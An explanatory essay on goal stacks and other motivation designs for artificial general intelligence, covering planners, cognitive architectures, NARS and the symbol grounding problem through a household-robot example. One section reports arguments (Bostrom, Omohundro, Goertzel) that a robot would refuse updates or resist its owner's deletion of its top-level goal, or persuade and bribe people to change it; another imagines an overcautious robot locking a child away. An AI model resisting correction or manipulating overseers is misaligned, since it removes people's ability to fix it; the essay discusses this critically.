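# Goal stacks and other ways of motivating an artificial general intelligence

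## What a goal stack is and what the dispute is about

A goal stack is a list of explicit goals that a computer program uses to keep track of what it is doing and what it has to do first. The program works on the goal at the top of the list. If it cannot achieve that goal directly, it adds a smaller goal above it, works on that one, and removes it once it is achieved. The last goal added is the first removed. The goal at the bottom, from which all the others derive, is called the top-level goal because it ranks highest.

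Goal stacks have long been used in programs that solve puzzles, plan the movements of robots or simulate human problem solving. The dispute is about whether they could also be the source of motivation in an artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but a workable one, from Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), is a system that can learn new concepts, interact with physical objects and behave with coherent purpose in the real world. Many writers have assumed that such a system would hold its goals as explicit statements, in the same internal language as its knowledge, and break them down into subgoals. Others doubt that explicit goals can motivate a machine that has to learn its concepts from scratch, and suggest built-in drives, trained reward or many weak preferences acting together instead.

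### A goal stack at work

Suppose someone gives a household robot the goal "cup in kitchen". The robot is in the kitchen with an empty hand. The cup is on a table in the living room, and the door between the two rooms is shut. The robot has a concept of each of these things. It can perform a few actions, and for each one it has a record of what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. To pick up a cup, for example, it has to be beside the cup.

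| Step | What the robot does | The stack afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the goal | cup in kitchen |
| 1 | Finds that the cup is in the living room. Chooses to carry it over, which requires the cup in its hand | cup in hand / cup in kitchen |
| 2 | Finds its hand empty. Chooses to pick the cup up, which requires being beside it | robot beside cup / cup in hand / cup in kitchen |
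| 3 | Finds itself in the wrong room. Chooses to drive to the cup, which requires an open door | door open / robot beside cup / cup in hand / cup in kitchen |
| 4 | Opens the door and removes the top item | robot beside cup / cup in hand / cup in kitchen |
| 5 | Drives to the cup and removes the top item | cup in hand / cup in kitchen |
| 6 | Picks up the cup and removes the top item | cup in kitchen |
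| 7 | Carries the cup to the kitchen, puts it down and removes the last item | (empty) |

Programmers call adding an item "pushing" and removing one "popping". In the first three steps the robot only pushes goals onto the stack, and nothing in the house moves until step 4.

A program fills its goal stack by means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the early years of AI research. Sacerdoti describes the procedure in *Automatic Problem Solving*, a survey of early planning programs. The program works out the difference between the present state and the goal, and chooses the action that would reduce this difference most. If it can perform the action at once, it does so and compares again. If it cannot, the action's preconditions become a new subgoal, and the program applies the same procedure to that. If it cannot reach the subgoal, it returns to the earlier difference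 and tries another action. For example, a robot facing a locked door might look for a way round through the garden. The planners in Sacerdoti's survey simulate these steps on a symbolic description of the world before they act. The robot in the table acts as it goes, which makes the trace easier to follow and does not change the logic of the stack.

A subgoal such as "door open" is on the list only because of "cup in kitchen", so if the owner cancels the order, the robot no longer has a reason to open the door. A strict stack handles such a change badly because the program examines only the top item. If somebody else brings the cup to the kitchen while the robot is trying to open the door, the robot will keep trying. Sacerdoti counts goals with several parts among the biggest sources of inefficiency in the basic method, since the program usually has no good reason to start with one part rather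 than another. Given "door shut and cup in kitchen", the robot may tick off the first part, which is already true, and then undo it by opening the door to fetch the cup.

To do any of this, the robot needs the components that Sacerdoti lists as basic to a problem solver: a description of the current state, a way to draw conclusions from it, and a model of what each action changes. The goals and these three components must share a vocabulary. The program could not compare "cup in kitchen" with the current state if the state description had no term for cups.

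### From planners to models of the mind

Means-ends analysis was the central search method of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and of STRIPS, an early planner for robots. It was at least as influential in psychology. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) suggested that one could view Newell and Simon's account as a general description of how human cognition is structured, although he thought it needed a notion of strength to explain why people vary and improve with practice.

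How the stack itself became part of theories of the mind is a slightly odd story. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that early researchers blurred two things, the order in which a mind takes its steps and the memory that supports this order. Someone who studies only the order can reasonably assume that an old goal will still be there when the program comes back to it. A stack delivers exactly that, and it let researchers simulate complicated problem solving without first working out a full theory of memory. The assumption then hardened into a claim about people. It became explicit in two cognitive architectures, John Anderson's ACT* and Newell's Soar. (A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes, independent of any particular task, on which researchers build programs for many different tasks.)

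It did not hold up well as a claim about people. Altmann and Trafton collect evidence that people take up their goals in highly idiosyncratic orders when a task does not force a last-in, first-out order, and that they systematically forget certain kinds of goals in a way that is hard to build into a stack. *Interrupting Problem Solving* adds two experiments in which people had to break off a problem for a short unrelated task. The stack in ACT-R, the successor of ACT*, predicts that people will recover the suspended goal instantly and without error. Instead they lost time, and more of it when the interrupting task was more demanding or came earlier in the problem.

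Altmann and Trafton's remedy was to switch off ACT-R's stack and treat a goal like any other item in memory. On their account, the most active goal directs behaviour. Old goals fade gradually and interfere with new ones, a new goal takes time to become strong enough to stand out, and a person needs a cue to recover a suspended goal. They tested a simulation of this account against people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a pile of disks from peg to peg and must repeatedly set one move aside to make another. In an earlier paper, *Memory for Goals: An Architectural Perspective*, they had proposed limiting the stack to two items so that modellers would stop using it to store a task's goals.

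ACT-R moved in the same direction. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which a goal module keeps track of current intentions and its buffer holds one unit of knowledge at a time. Anderson and his colleagues also wondered whether there is a single goal structure, partly because brain scans of people doing the Tower of Hanoi had shown three separate regions responding to the number of subgoals. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) notes that such tight limits force ACT-R programs to keep much of their intermediate material in long-term memory. The cup-fetching robot would then have to remember "cup in hand" at the right moment, and might fail to.

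Soar kept a stack but filled it with substates, which are separate workspaces for reasoning about gaps in the system's knowledge. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that the system reaches an impasse whenever it lacks the knowledge to propose an action, choose between actions or carry one out. It then creates a substate to reason about that gap, and a further impasse inside the substate produces another below it. Laird has used both "subgoal" and "substate" but now prefers "substate", because any information about a subgoal is only part of what the workspace holds. If the robot selects "fetch" and has no rule that directly implements fetching, it enters a substate and finds smaller actions there, such as going to the object and picking it up. Soar then compiles what it worked out into new rules, so with practice the same impasse need not arise again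 and the stack gets shallower.

Soar also removes substates in a different way from ordinary popping. It keeps checking every level, and when a higher level becomes able to make a decision, it removes everything beneath that level. In Laird's example, a tower-building program is stuck choosing between several blocks when a person takes away all but one of them. The choice is now obvious, so the deliberation ends. A Soar version of the household robot could therefore give up on the door once it saw the cup in the kitchen. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, still describes ACT-R by its goal buffer and Soar by the substates that impasses create.

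A third architecture, CLARION, offers its users both a goal stack and a goal list, which Wilson, Helie and Sun describe in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*. The stack has three operations (push, pop and do nothing). In the list, position is irrelevant. Goals on the list compete to become active, recent ones have an advantage, and the system can alternate between two goals, which a stack does not allow. They regard the list as the realistic choice and the stack as "too idealistic", a rough approximation that loses much of the subtlety of handling several goals.

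Most of this evidence concerns human beings, who forget. A computer can keep a list of forty subgoals intact, so the psychological evidence is not yet a case against building a goal stack into a machine. The reasons for Soar's changes do apply to machines, because conditions in a house with other people will constantly change while a robot works on a subgoal. But this is an argument for a more flexible stack, and it leaves open where the goal at the bottom comes from.

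### Goals, utilities, rewards and drives

Arguments about AGI motivation often slide between a goal stack and several other things that also influence what a system does.

A goal stack is a control structure. It settles what to work on next. It does not rank outcomes, beyond separating those that satisfy a goal from those that do not. If the robot drops the cup and breaks it, "cup in kitchen" is unsatisfied, just as it would be if the robot had never set out. A utility function supplies the ranking: it assigns a number to each outcome according to how far the system prefers it. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

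EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

that is, the utility of each possible outcome *s*, weighted by its probability given the action and added up. Say that a cup delivered intact is worth 10 and a broken one −50. Carrying it fast, with a one in ten chance of dropping it, has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Carrying it slowly, with a chance of one in a hundred, has 9.4. The stack would look the same in both cases.

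A system can have a goal stack without a utility function, or the reverse. The design that Loosemore attributes to much of the writing on AGI has both. It contains goal statements, machinery for splitting them into subgoals, and a utility function over states of the world whose expected value the system tries to maximise. He describes it as an extrapolation from Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis. ACT-R uses "utility" more narrowly, for a number that ranks ways of pursuing a goal the system already has. Anderson and colleagues define the utility of a rule as PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the current goal, G is the value of that goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time.

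Reward is also a number, but a system consults its utility function when it chooses, whereas it learns from reward, which changes how it will tend to choose later. In Soar, programmers write rules that produce reward when, for instance, the robot has picked up the object, and the system uses that reward to adjust its preferences between actions. Laird adds that these learned preferences count only when the system's other knowledge doesn't settle the choice, so a programmer can rule out collisions from the start and leave the details of steering to learning. CLARION also has to produce its reward internally. Wilson and colleagues point out that an agent's environment changes state but doesn't supply a score, so a module must evaluate the new state in light of the current goal and the active drives. In both systems the reward may depend on an existing goal, whereas other designs use reward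 to produce the goals.

A drive is a built-in tendency whose strength depends on an internal need and the current situation. A robot with a low battery and a charging dock in view might be drawn towards the dock without having an explicit goal such as "battery full". CLARION has many drives active at once and uses them to select one explicit goal to pursue at a time.

The motivation system is whatever part of the machine determines what it tries to do, as distinct from the part that works out how to do it. It may contain any of the things above. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) observes that a great deal of research deals with achieving goals and much less with how and why a machine should come to have them. It divides the neglected part into encoding drives, generating particular goals from them, and selecting which goals to act on. Morignot and Hayes-Roth,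 in *Why does an Agent Act*, likewise use "motivations" for a mechanism that both generates goals and selects among them. In this account, a goal stack comes late in the process, once there is a goal to push onto it.

A system needs more than a stack to count as a goal-stack system in the sense that matters for AGI. Its explicit goals must be its motivation, and the goal at the bottom of the stack must come from the person who wrote it, not from a deeper motive within the system. Soar and ACT-R don't require motivation to work this way. Laird writes that Soar has no predefined structure for goals, and in practice the task usually comes from a programmer or an instruction. The success of Soar and ACT-R with goals and subgoals is good evidence that explicit goals can organise behaviour, but weak evidence about what would motivate a machine that nobody is instructing.

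### The robot on its first day

The cup was an easy case because the robot already knew about cups. A harder case is the same robot on the day it leaves the factory. It has cameras, microphones, touch sensors, motors and a learning mechanism that can find regularities in the sensor data. It has no concept of a person, meaning no internal representation it could use to recognise people, predict what they will do or reason about them. When a small child crosses the room, the robot receives a moving patch of colour and some noise. Its makers want it to eventually keep this child safe, which will require it to notice that she is climbing towards the stove, foresee the burn and step in, all in circumstances that nobody listed beforehand.

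Household robots have long served as examples in this field. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) uses a "robot nursemaid" domain, and the 2011 survey starts with a futuristic household robot. The robot here starts with less than those do. Its makers can put whatever they like into it on the first day, but if they write "keep the child safe" at the bottom of its stack, it does not yet have anything that the word "child" could refer to.

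Richard Loosemore drew the contrast between goal stacks and a separate motivational system in mailing-list posts from 2005. Michael Wilson's reply, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005), quotes him as proposing a "motivational/emotional system that is distinct from the immediate goal stack". Loosemore thought the two were related but should not be confused. He wanted to put different motivational systems into small artificial minds, let these interact in simple virtual worlds, and observe how stable they were and how they behaved under threat. Wilson found the experiments broadly reasonable but called the plan as a whole "ridiculously unsafe", because he thought trial and error would not produce a stable and friendly motivational system. Loosemore later described his alternative in more detail, as a large set of weak constraints that jointly determine what the system does.

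The two sides have since disagreed on three questions. The first is whether a goal must be stated in concepts that the system itself has. If so, nobody can give the robot the goal of keeping the child safe until it has learned what a child is. The second is whether the robot can have coherent motivation before it has such concepts, or only reflexes and a tendency to learn. The third is whether the robot's motivation to protect the child, once it has one, would be more stable if it were spread over many drives, constraints or trained dispositions than if it rested on a single top-level goal.

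## The case for goals written down explicitly

Suppose the robot has worked in the house for a year and has learned what a child is. Its top-level goal is "child safe". Its owner finds it standing in the kitchen doorway and wants to know why. If the robot runs on a goal stack, she can print the list and read "doorway blocked / child away from stove / child safe". She sees that the robot is guarding the stove, decides this is excessive because she is cooking there herself, and deletes the first two items. She does not have to retrain the robot or understand how it steers. If its motivation consisted of millions of numbers adjusted during training, she would have to guess its goals from its behaviour.

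A program can also check such a list. Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, rank an agent's goals by priority and require its chosen goals to be consistent with one another. When a lower-priority goal clashes with the rest, the agent makes it inactive rather than dropping it for good. The robot could suspend "floor clean" during the child's nap and resume it afterwards.

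A planner can also use new knowledge to pursue an existing explicit goal. "Child away from stove" describes a state without specifying how to reach it. If the robot discovers that the child will follow a rolling ball anywhere, the planner can immediately use this for a goal written a year earlier. A robot with only a trained habit of blocking the doorway would probably need more training before it rolled a ball.

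Finally, a written goal can define when the robot should stop. Once the cup is in the kitchen, the robot removes that goal and turns to something else. A system that maximises expected utility has no built-in end point. Unless checking lowers utility in some other way, it might go back to look at the cup for ever, because each look makes success slightly more certain. But a written goal has this advantage only if it can be finished. The robot can never remove "child safe", because it has to keep the child safe tomorrow as well.

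### Keeping a goal from changing

The safety argument for explicit goals concerns systems that can alter themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, which serve no further goal. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

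Suppose the manufacturer offers an update that would improve the robot's steering but erase the goal "child safe". A robot that represents this goal can predict that it would stop guarding the child after the update, and that she would then be in more danger. It can then refuse the update or ask for a version that keeps the goal. If the robot only tended to protect the child, without representing her safety as a goal, it would have no goal to compare the update's effects with.

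Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, wanted designers to rely on this kind of stability. According to Waser's *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed in 2004 that only an explicit and unalterable top-level goal, to fulfil an idealised version of what humanity wants, would reduce the danger sufficiently. Waser disagreed because he thought people are too diverse for anyone to find a coherent set of goals for all of them. Yudkowsky later wrote that a true AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications. To know that a goal has survived a change, designers must be able to find it before and afterwards, which is much easier if somebody has written it down.

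None of this requires a last-in, first-out list, and some of it assumes a utility function instead. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. (His "drives" are tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced system unless something counteracts them, not built-in needs like the robot's need to recharge.) He explains why in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). One might directly describe a simple goal such as playing chess, but a machine that should also play checkers has to weigh the two against each other. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, find plain goals inadequate for the same reason.

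Bostrom mostly writes about final goals, but he also refers to an agent's utility function when he lists exceptions to goal-content integrity. An agent might delete part of that function if storing it takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. It might also change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. The safety argument therefore supports keeping an explicit record of what the system is ultimately for, whatever form that record takes.

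This argument is also in tension with the kitchen scene. The owner could delete "doorway blocked" because it was a subgoal. If she tried to delete "child safe", then by Bostrom's argument the robot would have a reason to resist her, and that reason would be just as good if the manufacturer had written the goal badly. So designers who want the system to protect its top-level goal but still let people correct it will have to specify whose changes count as accidents.

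### Many goals at once

Beaudoin and Sloman hold that human beings have several independent motivators, so no single top-level goal could explain all their behaviour. The most developed attempt to give a machine explicit goals but no single top-level goal is Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Wang, who has worked on NARS since the early 1990s, designed it for conditions in which a system never has enough knowledge, time or memory.

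In NARS, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true. Some goals come from outside, and the system derives the others. It can derive the goal P from the goal Q and the belief "if P, then Q". This resembles means-ends analysis, but NARS doesn't pursue a derived goal immediately. It first uses the new goal to adjust P's desire-value, a pair of numbers attached to the statement, and pursues P only if the result is high enough.

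In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer define this pair in terms of evidence. If a system has *w* pieces of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ of them are positive, the statement has a frequency *f* = *w*⁺/*w* and a confidence *c* = *w*/(*w* + 1). The desire-value of P is the frequency and confidence of "P leads to the desired state", where the desired state stands for the satisfaction of all the system's goals. If the robot has considered four consequences of opening a window and three are good, the desire-value of "window open" is ⟨0.75; 0.8⟩.

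Wang and Hammer reject a single utility function for the whole system. They argue that an AGI will have many conflicting goals that change over time, and could not evaluate every action against all of them before it has to act. NARS builds up the desirability of an action gradually, from whichever goals it has had time to consider.

### Whether to vacuum

It is early afternoon, the child is asleep, and the robot has two goals of equal strength. It wants a clean floor, with desire-value ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩, and it wants to avoid waking the child, with the same values. It believes that vacuuming leads to a clean floor, ⟨0.9; 0.9⟩, and that vacuuming wakes the child, ⟨0.8; 0.9⟩. (The numbers are invented.)

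The *NAL Specification*, which sets out the logic of NARS, gives the formulas. Deduction multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get the new confidence. To combine two desire-values for the same action, the system converts each confidence back into an amount of evidence, *w* = *c*/(1 − *c*), and adds the amounts.

| What the robot considers | Calculation | Desire-value of "vacuum" |
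|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | *f* = 0.9 × 1.0; *c* = 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 | ⟨0.90; 0.73⟩ |
| Sleeping child | Reasons to avoid vacuuming: *f* = 0.8 × 1.0; *c* = 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9. Swap positive and negative evidence | ⟨0.20; 0.65⟩ |
| Both together | Evidence: 2.69 + 1.84 = 4.53, of which positive: 2.42 + 0.37 = 2.79 | ⟨0.62; 0.82⟩ |

The confidence rises in the last row although the goals disagree, because it measures only how much evidence the robot has taken into account.

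The robot still has to decide. It first reduces the pair to a single expected desirability, *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5, which is 0.79 for the clean floor alone and 0.59 for both goals together. It then applies the decision rule

plausibility × (desirability − 0.5) + 0.5 > *t*,

where plausibility expresses how sure the robot is that it can carry out the action, and *t* is a threshold above 0.5. Take a plausibility of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6. With only the floor in mind, the robot gets 0.76 and starts the vacuum cleaner. With both goals in mind it gets 0.59 and leaves the floor alone.

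The robot decides separately whether to take each action, so it does not need a complete list of alternatives to rank. But if it had run out of time after the first row, it would have woken the child. Wang and Hammer accept this limitation. NARS considers as much as its resources allow, and may miss something relevant.

The second row also depends on a recent repair. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, ordinary deduction gives a low desire-value to an action that interferes with a goal. Suppose the robot had the goal "child asleep" and believed that the child stays asleep in only a fifth of cases when it vacuums, ⟨0.2; 0.9⟩. Deduction gives "vacuum" a desire-value of ⟨0.20; 0.16⟩. Because the low frequency also lowers the confidence, the risk of waking the child hardly counts against vacuuming, and the robot ends up at 0.74 and vacuums.

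Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, distinguishes avoiding an event from pursuing its absence. NARS programmers have usually written "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt". In Xu's example, a system has learned that pressing a button is usually followed by no hurt (frequency 0.9), but that pressing it while a light is on is often followed by hurt (0.7). From the first belief, the system derives a goal to press the button, and it may do so even when the light is on. Similarly, a robot with the goal "child not hurt" might spend its day switching lamps on and off, because the child is nearly always unhurt afterwards.

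Xu's remedy is the anti-goal, an event to avoid. The system also becomes averse to whatever causes the event, which is how the robot got its reasons against vacuuming. It takes action to prevent the event only if it has evidence that the event follows when it does nothing and does not follow when it acts. Xu tried the rules on a minimal system that pressed a button at random for 80 cycles and then followed its derived goals for another 80. It reached the expected decision in all four cases, two about getting food and two about avoiding hurt. This checks the rules with a vocabulary of a few words, but does not test a full NARS. Anti-goals matter here because keeping a child safe is largely a matter of avoiding things. The owner can easily read the goal "child not hurt", but that does not help her if the words mean something different under the robot's inference rules.

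### Goals that outlive their reasons

Unlike a goal stack, NARS processes a subgoal independently of the goal it came from. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book on the theory behind NARS, the subgoal may remain after its parent goal has gone, and may even come to work against the parent. The book calls this goal alienation, and takes the idea from what the psychologist Gordon Allport named functional autonomy.

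The robot might derive the goal "stair gate shut" from the goal "child safe". Two years later the child can manage the stairs, but the robot still shuts the gate, which is a nuisance. If the shut gate keeps her upstairs during a fire, the derived goal puts her in danger.

The book presents alienation as a drawback that comes with intelligence. Remembering where every goal came from would be very inefficient, if not impossible. A subgoal may also still be useful to other goals, or become useful again. A system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with the original ones would be a conventional computer, which does literally what people ask. Many human interests, including art and games, seem to have begun as means to something else.

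In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) argues against Yudkowsky and Omohundro that no system can know all the consequences of its actions, so nobody can guarantee that its derived goals will stay consistent with the goals it was given. He agrees with Omohundro that a system will probably derive goals such as acquiring resources. But he points out that people have dangerous goals too, and mostly balance them against others. He thinks designers should keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than try to stop them from forming. *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that controlling what a system does depends as much on its experience as on its original goals.

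I think the argument about inefficiency counts against recording the origin of every goal, but it doesn't show that a robot couldn't do this for the few dozen goals that concern the child and check those again whenever something important changes. Wang's argument about knowledge is stronger. A perfect record would show that "stair gate shut" serves "child safe", but not that it no longer does on this particular night.

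### Goals about goals

If a system's goals are bound to change, designers might try to control how they change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes doing this with metagoals, which are goals about the system's own goals. One kind aims at goal stability, keeping the top-level goals much as they are while the system rewrites other parts of itself. The other aims at moderated goal evolution, which lets the top-level goals change, but only gradually.

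Goertzel prefers explicit goals to locking part of the software against changes. He expects the adaptable parts of a system to work around the fixed ones, and thinks a capable system could persuade or bribe people to change what it could not change itself. Having other AI systems monitor it would help only if those systems had suitable motives.

His mathematics treats the system as a probability distribution over its possible states, and each round of self-modification as a function *F* that turns one distribution into the next. Suppose that *F* always brings two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor:

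d(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · d(*x*, *y*), with *c* < 1.

The Contraction Mapping Theorem then guarantees exactly one distribution that *F* leaves unchanged, and repeated self-modification leads towards it. If *c* is 0.5, a system that starts 8 units away is at most 4 units away after one round, 2 after the second and 1 after the third. A goal-stability metagoal is meant to make self-modification behave like this. For moderated evolution, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under different conditions. It provides no procedure for finding that point, so he turns to approximations. In practice, he suggests that the system change gradually when it can manage to and return to stability when too much is uncertain.

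He describes the proofs as rough sketches and does not expect a complete solution. A further difficulty is that, under the theorem, the system reaches the same end point from every starting point, so *F*, rather than the goals a designer writes on the first day, determines where it settles. Stability is therefore not enough for the child's parents, who would also want some reason to think that "child safe" is among the goals that become stable.

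Sometimes a goal no longer applies. The child grows up and leaves home, and the robot has nothing left to do. *La VIDA* (Addison, 2026) studies agents in this position that can reason about their goals and choose new ones. Addison adds a motivation system that both prompts and restrains the agent. The agent looks for useful goals that fit its motivations, which adjust slightly with experience. In her experiments, agents with the motivation system pursued more useful goals on average than agents without it. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a similar, earlier design, illustrated with a Mars rover that generates new goals from changes in its drives while planning and acting.

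Both designs keep the main advantages of written goals, since a planner still receives an explicit goal that people can inspect. But an underlying process now produces that goal, so motivation no longer starts with the goal itself. Anyone who wants to know why the robot chose it has to examine that process.

### What builders use

Loosemore objected to this whole discussion in an online exchange about his 2014 paper. He claimed that people who build real AI systems consider a goal stack with a utility function unworkable, and that the design now appears only in papers by academics who build nothing.

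The systems in this section support his narrow point, since none of them relies on one written goal and a procedure for splitting it up. NARS has neither a strict stack nor an overall utility function, and Wang gives reasons for leaving both out. Goertzel writes that top-level goals only partly drive his AGI design, PRIMUS, which also relies on spontaneous self-organisation. Addison and Coddington put a motivation system underneath their goals.

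The objection fails as a claim about explicit goals in general, though, because NARS is running software. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses a version built for practical, real-time work, and *DriftScript* (2026) describes an engine that carries out an operation when its expectation value exceeds a threshold, much as in the vacuuming example. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang lists projects with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and with Cisco, including work on warning drivers of collisions and detecting anomalies in cities. These projects combined NARS with other techniques and had narrow tasks, so they are evidence that explicit goals are practical, but not that such goals could motivate an AGI.

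Agents built on large language models are a more familiar case. In 2025 and 2026, many of them worked from a written task and a list of subtasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can draw up a to-do list, mark an item as in progress and tick it off when done. The list is part of the context, the text the model receives before it produces its next step, and the user can read it too. The list looks much like the cup-fetching robot's stack, except that the agent can reorder it or add to it anywhere.

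The underlying mechanism is different. A trained model writes the subtasks, and its training also disposes it to carry them out. No means-ends procedure compares the list with a description of the world. Loosemore could fairly point out that the list is not the source of the agent's motivation. How far the list governs what the agent does is a separate question, which belongs with the evidence on stability. But builders chose to include explicit goals when they could have left them out, for much the same reasons as the robot's owner in the kitchen. They could do this because the model, unlike the robot on its first day, had already learned the concepts people use to write their tasks.

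## Why a goal has to be stated in the system's own concepts

Writing "keep the child safe" at the bottom of the household robot's goal stack does not make the robot understand the words. Richard Loosemore based an argument against goal stacks on this difference between a goal's wording and its meaning, while disputing Omohundro's claim that advanced AI systems would want to improve themselves.

### "Improve Thyself"

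The exchange took place on the AGI mailing list in 2008, the year Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference. Mark Waser restated the drives one at a time and defended them. Loosemore asked what each drive would amount to in a particular design, and Waser answered him point by point.

Loosemore wrote that a goal-stack system's drive to improve itself would be a top-level goal in its knowledge representation language, something like "Improve Thyself". He was willing to believe that a goal stack works, more or less, for small concrete goals such as putting a red pyramid on a green block. But people assumed that it would scale up to vague goals, and nobody had tried it on a system meant to be generally intelligent. The system could interpret "Improve Thyself" in any number of ways, so Loosemore called its behaviour "completely indeterminate".

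One can set the argument out in five premises:

1. In a goal-stack system, the top-level goal is a statement in the same internal language as the system's knowledge.
2. Such a statement consists of the system's own concepts, and has only the content that these concepts and the system's reasoning give it.
3. To act on the goal, the system has to interpret it, which means deciding what would satisfy it and which subgoals lead there.
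4. An abstract goal allows many interpretations, and they lead to different behaviour.
5. A system that learns its concepts from experience starts without most of the concepts in which people would state its goals.

Premises 1 to 4 lead to the interpretation problem, which is that the wording of an abstract goal does not settle what the system will do. Loosemore argues for this in his message. Premises 1, 2 and 5 lead to the missing-concept problem, which is that a goal cannot direct the system until the system has the concepts the goal uses. Premise 5 is an addition to his argument, although it fits his view that an AGI would have to grow up from something like infancy.

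The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which people on the other side of the dispute accept. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier mailing-list post that "goals and subgoals are thoughts, not source code." According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the terms in a NARS statement can have desire-values too, and a robot with no term for children would have nothing to attach a desire-value to. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might be motivated, likewise holds that a system can only want things in its world-model.

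Waser disagreed with premise 4, or at least with how Loosemore used it. He thought "Improve Thyself" was indeterminate only because Loosemore had given it no criteria for success, and that the real goal was to become better at achieving an arbitrary set of goals that somebody will specify later. This is a fair reply, since the longer goal suggests a test. One could give the system a hundred varied tasks before and after a change and count how many it completes. But somebody has to choose the tasks, and the choice matters because a system that improves at household chores may get worse at chemistry. As the test specifies the behaviour more exactly, the abstract phrase contributes less to determining it.

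Waser also denied that Omohundro's argument, which was about systems "of any design", depended on a goal stack. He thought its hidden assumption was that the system optimises something. If he is right, Loosemore's argument does not refute Omohundro's, but it still applies to any optimiser whose target someone has written in terms the system must interpret.

Loosemore's phrase "completely indeterminate" now looks too strong. People give agents built on language models vague instructions such as "improve this code", and the agents usually do something the user would recognise as an improvement. A model trained differently could respond differently to the same instruction, because the interpretation comes from the training, as premises 2 and 3 would lead one to expect. Loosemore was right that the text does not fix the behaviour, but wrong to infer that the behaviour would be random.

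### The robot and the words "keep the child safe"

After its first year, the robot has a usable concept of a child, but it could still satisfy the words "child safe" in ways the child's parents would reject. They would accept it standing between her and the stove. It could also satisfy the words by shutting her in her bedroom, following her everywhere with its arms out, or persuading her parents to give up cooking, none of which they would accept.

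*The problem of pseudofriendliness*, an online essay, offers notation for the missing step. It treats a goal as a partly specified state of the world, and introduces an "interpretation system" that takes the goal and returns three things: a state that may differ from the original, a collection of possible sets of subgoals, and one chosen subgoal. A sensible robot that receives "child safe" might return the state "child unhurt and free to play", two sets of subgoals (block the stove, or take her to the garden), and the choice "block the stove". An overcautious robot might return "child unhurt", leave out the freedom to play, and choose "bedroom door locked". Both robots would have the same item at the bottom of their stacks. Being able to read the stack helped the owner in the kitchen, but here she could not tell from it which robot she had bought.

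On its first day, the robot has no term for a child, so it cannot interpret the goal at all, even wrongly. Its planner can look for an action that lists "child safe" among its effects, but it will find none and will either report failure or keep searching. The goal leads to no dangerous action only because it leads to no action at all. The robot needs some other motive to begin learning. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, suggested curiosity, without which he thought the system "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

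Adding definitions does not help by itself. The makers could store "a child is a young person" and "a person is a human being", and the robot could draw correct conclusions from these sentences without being able to pick out the girl in front of it. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper with that title. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to categories the system can detect through its senses, and building further symbols out of those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". The robot could learn "child" from "small person" in the same way, but only once it can recognise people.

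Philosophers still dispute whether a system that has learned only from text has grounded concepts. The robot's makers don't need to settle it, because their robot has cameras and will learn from more than text.

### Ways round the missing concept

The most direct reply is to reject premise 5 and build the vocabulary in by hand. Doug Lenat launched Cyc, the best-known attempt, in 1984. According to an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, the project aims to create a knowledge base that covers the basic concepts and rules of how the world works. Lenat said in the episode that he and his colleagues at Stanford had worked on language programs, robots and expert systems, and "kept hitting the very same brick wall". The project was still going decades later, which suggests how much labour is involved.

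Writing these definitions raises other problems besides the labour. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft book chapter, Marvin Minsky counts commonsense ways of reasoning as part of common sense, along with the facts. One of his imaginary speakers also points out that what people find obvious depends on their communities. Some parents think a nine-year-old is safe walking to school alone, while others would call the police, and whoever writes the robot's definition of safety has to choose between these views. The definition must also be connected to the robot's cameras, usually by training the robot to recognise children from examples, which means its makers are relying on a learned concept again.

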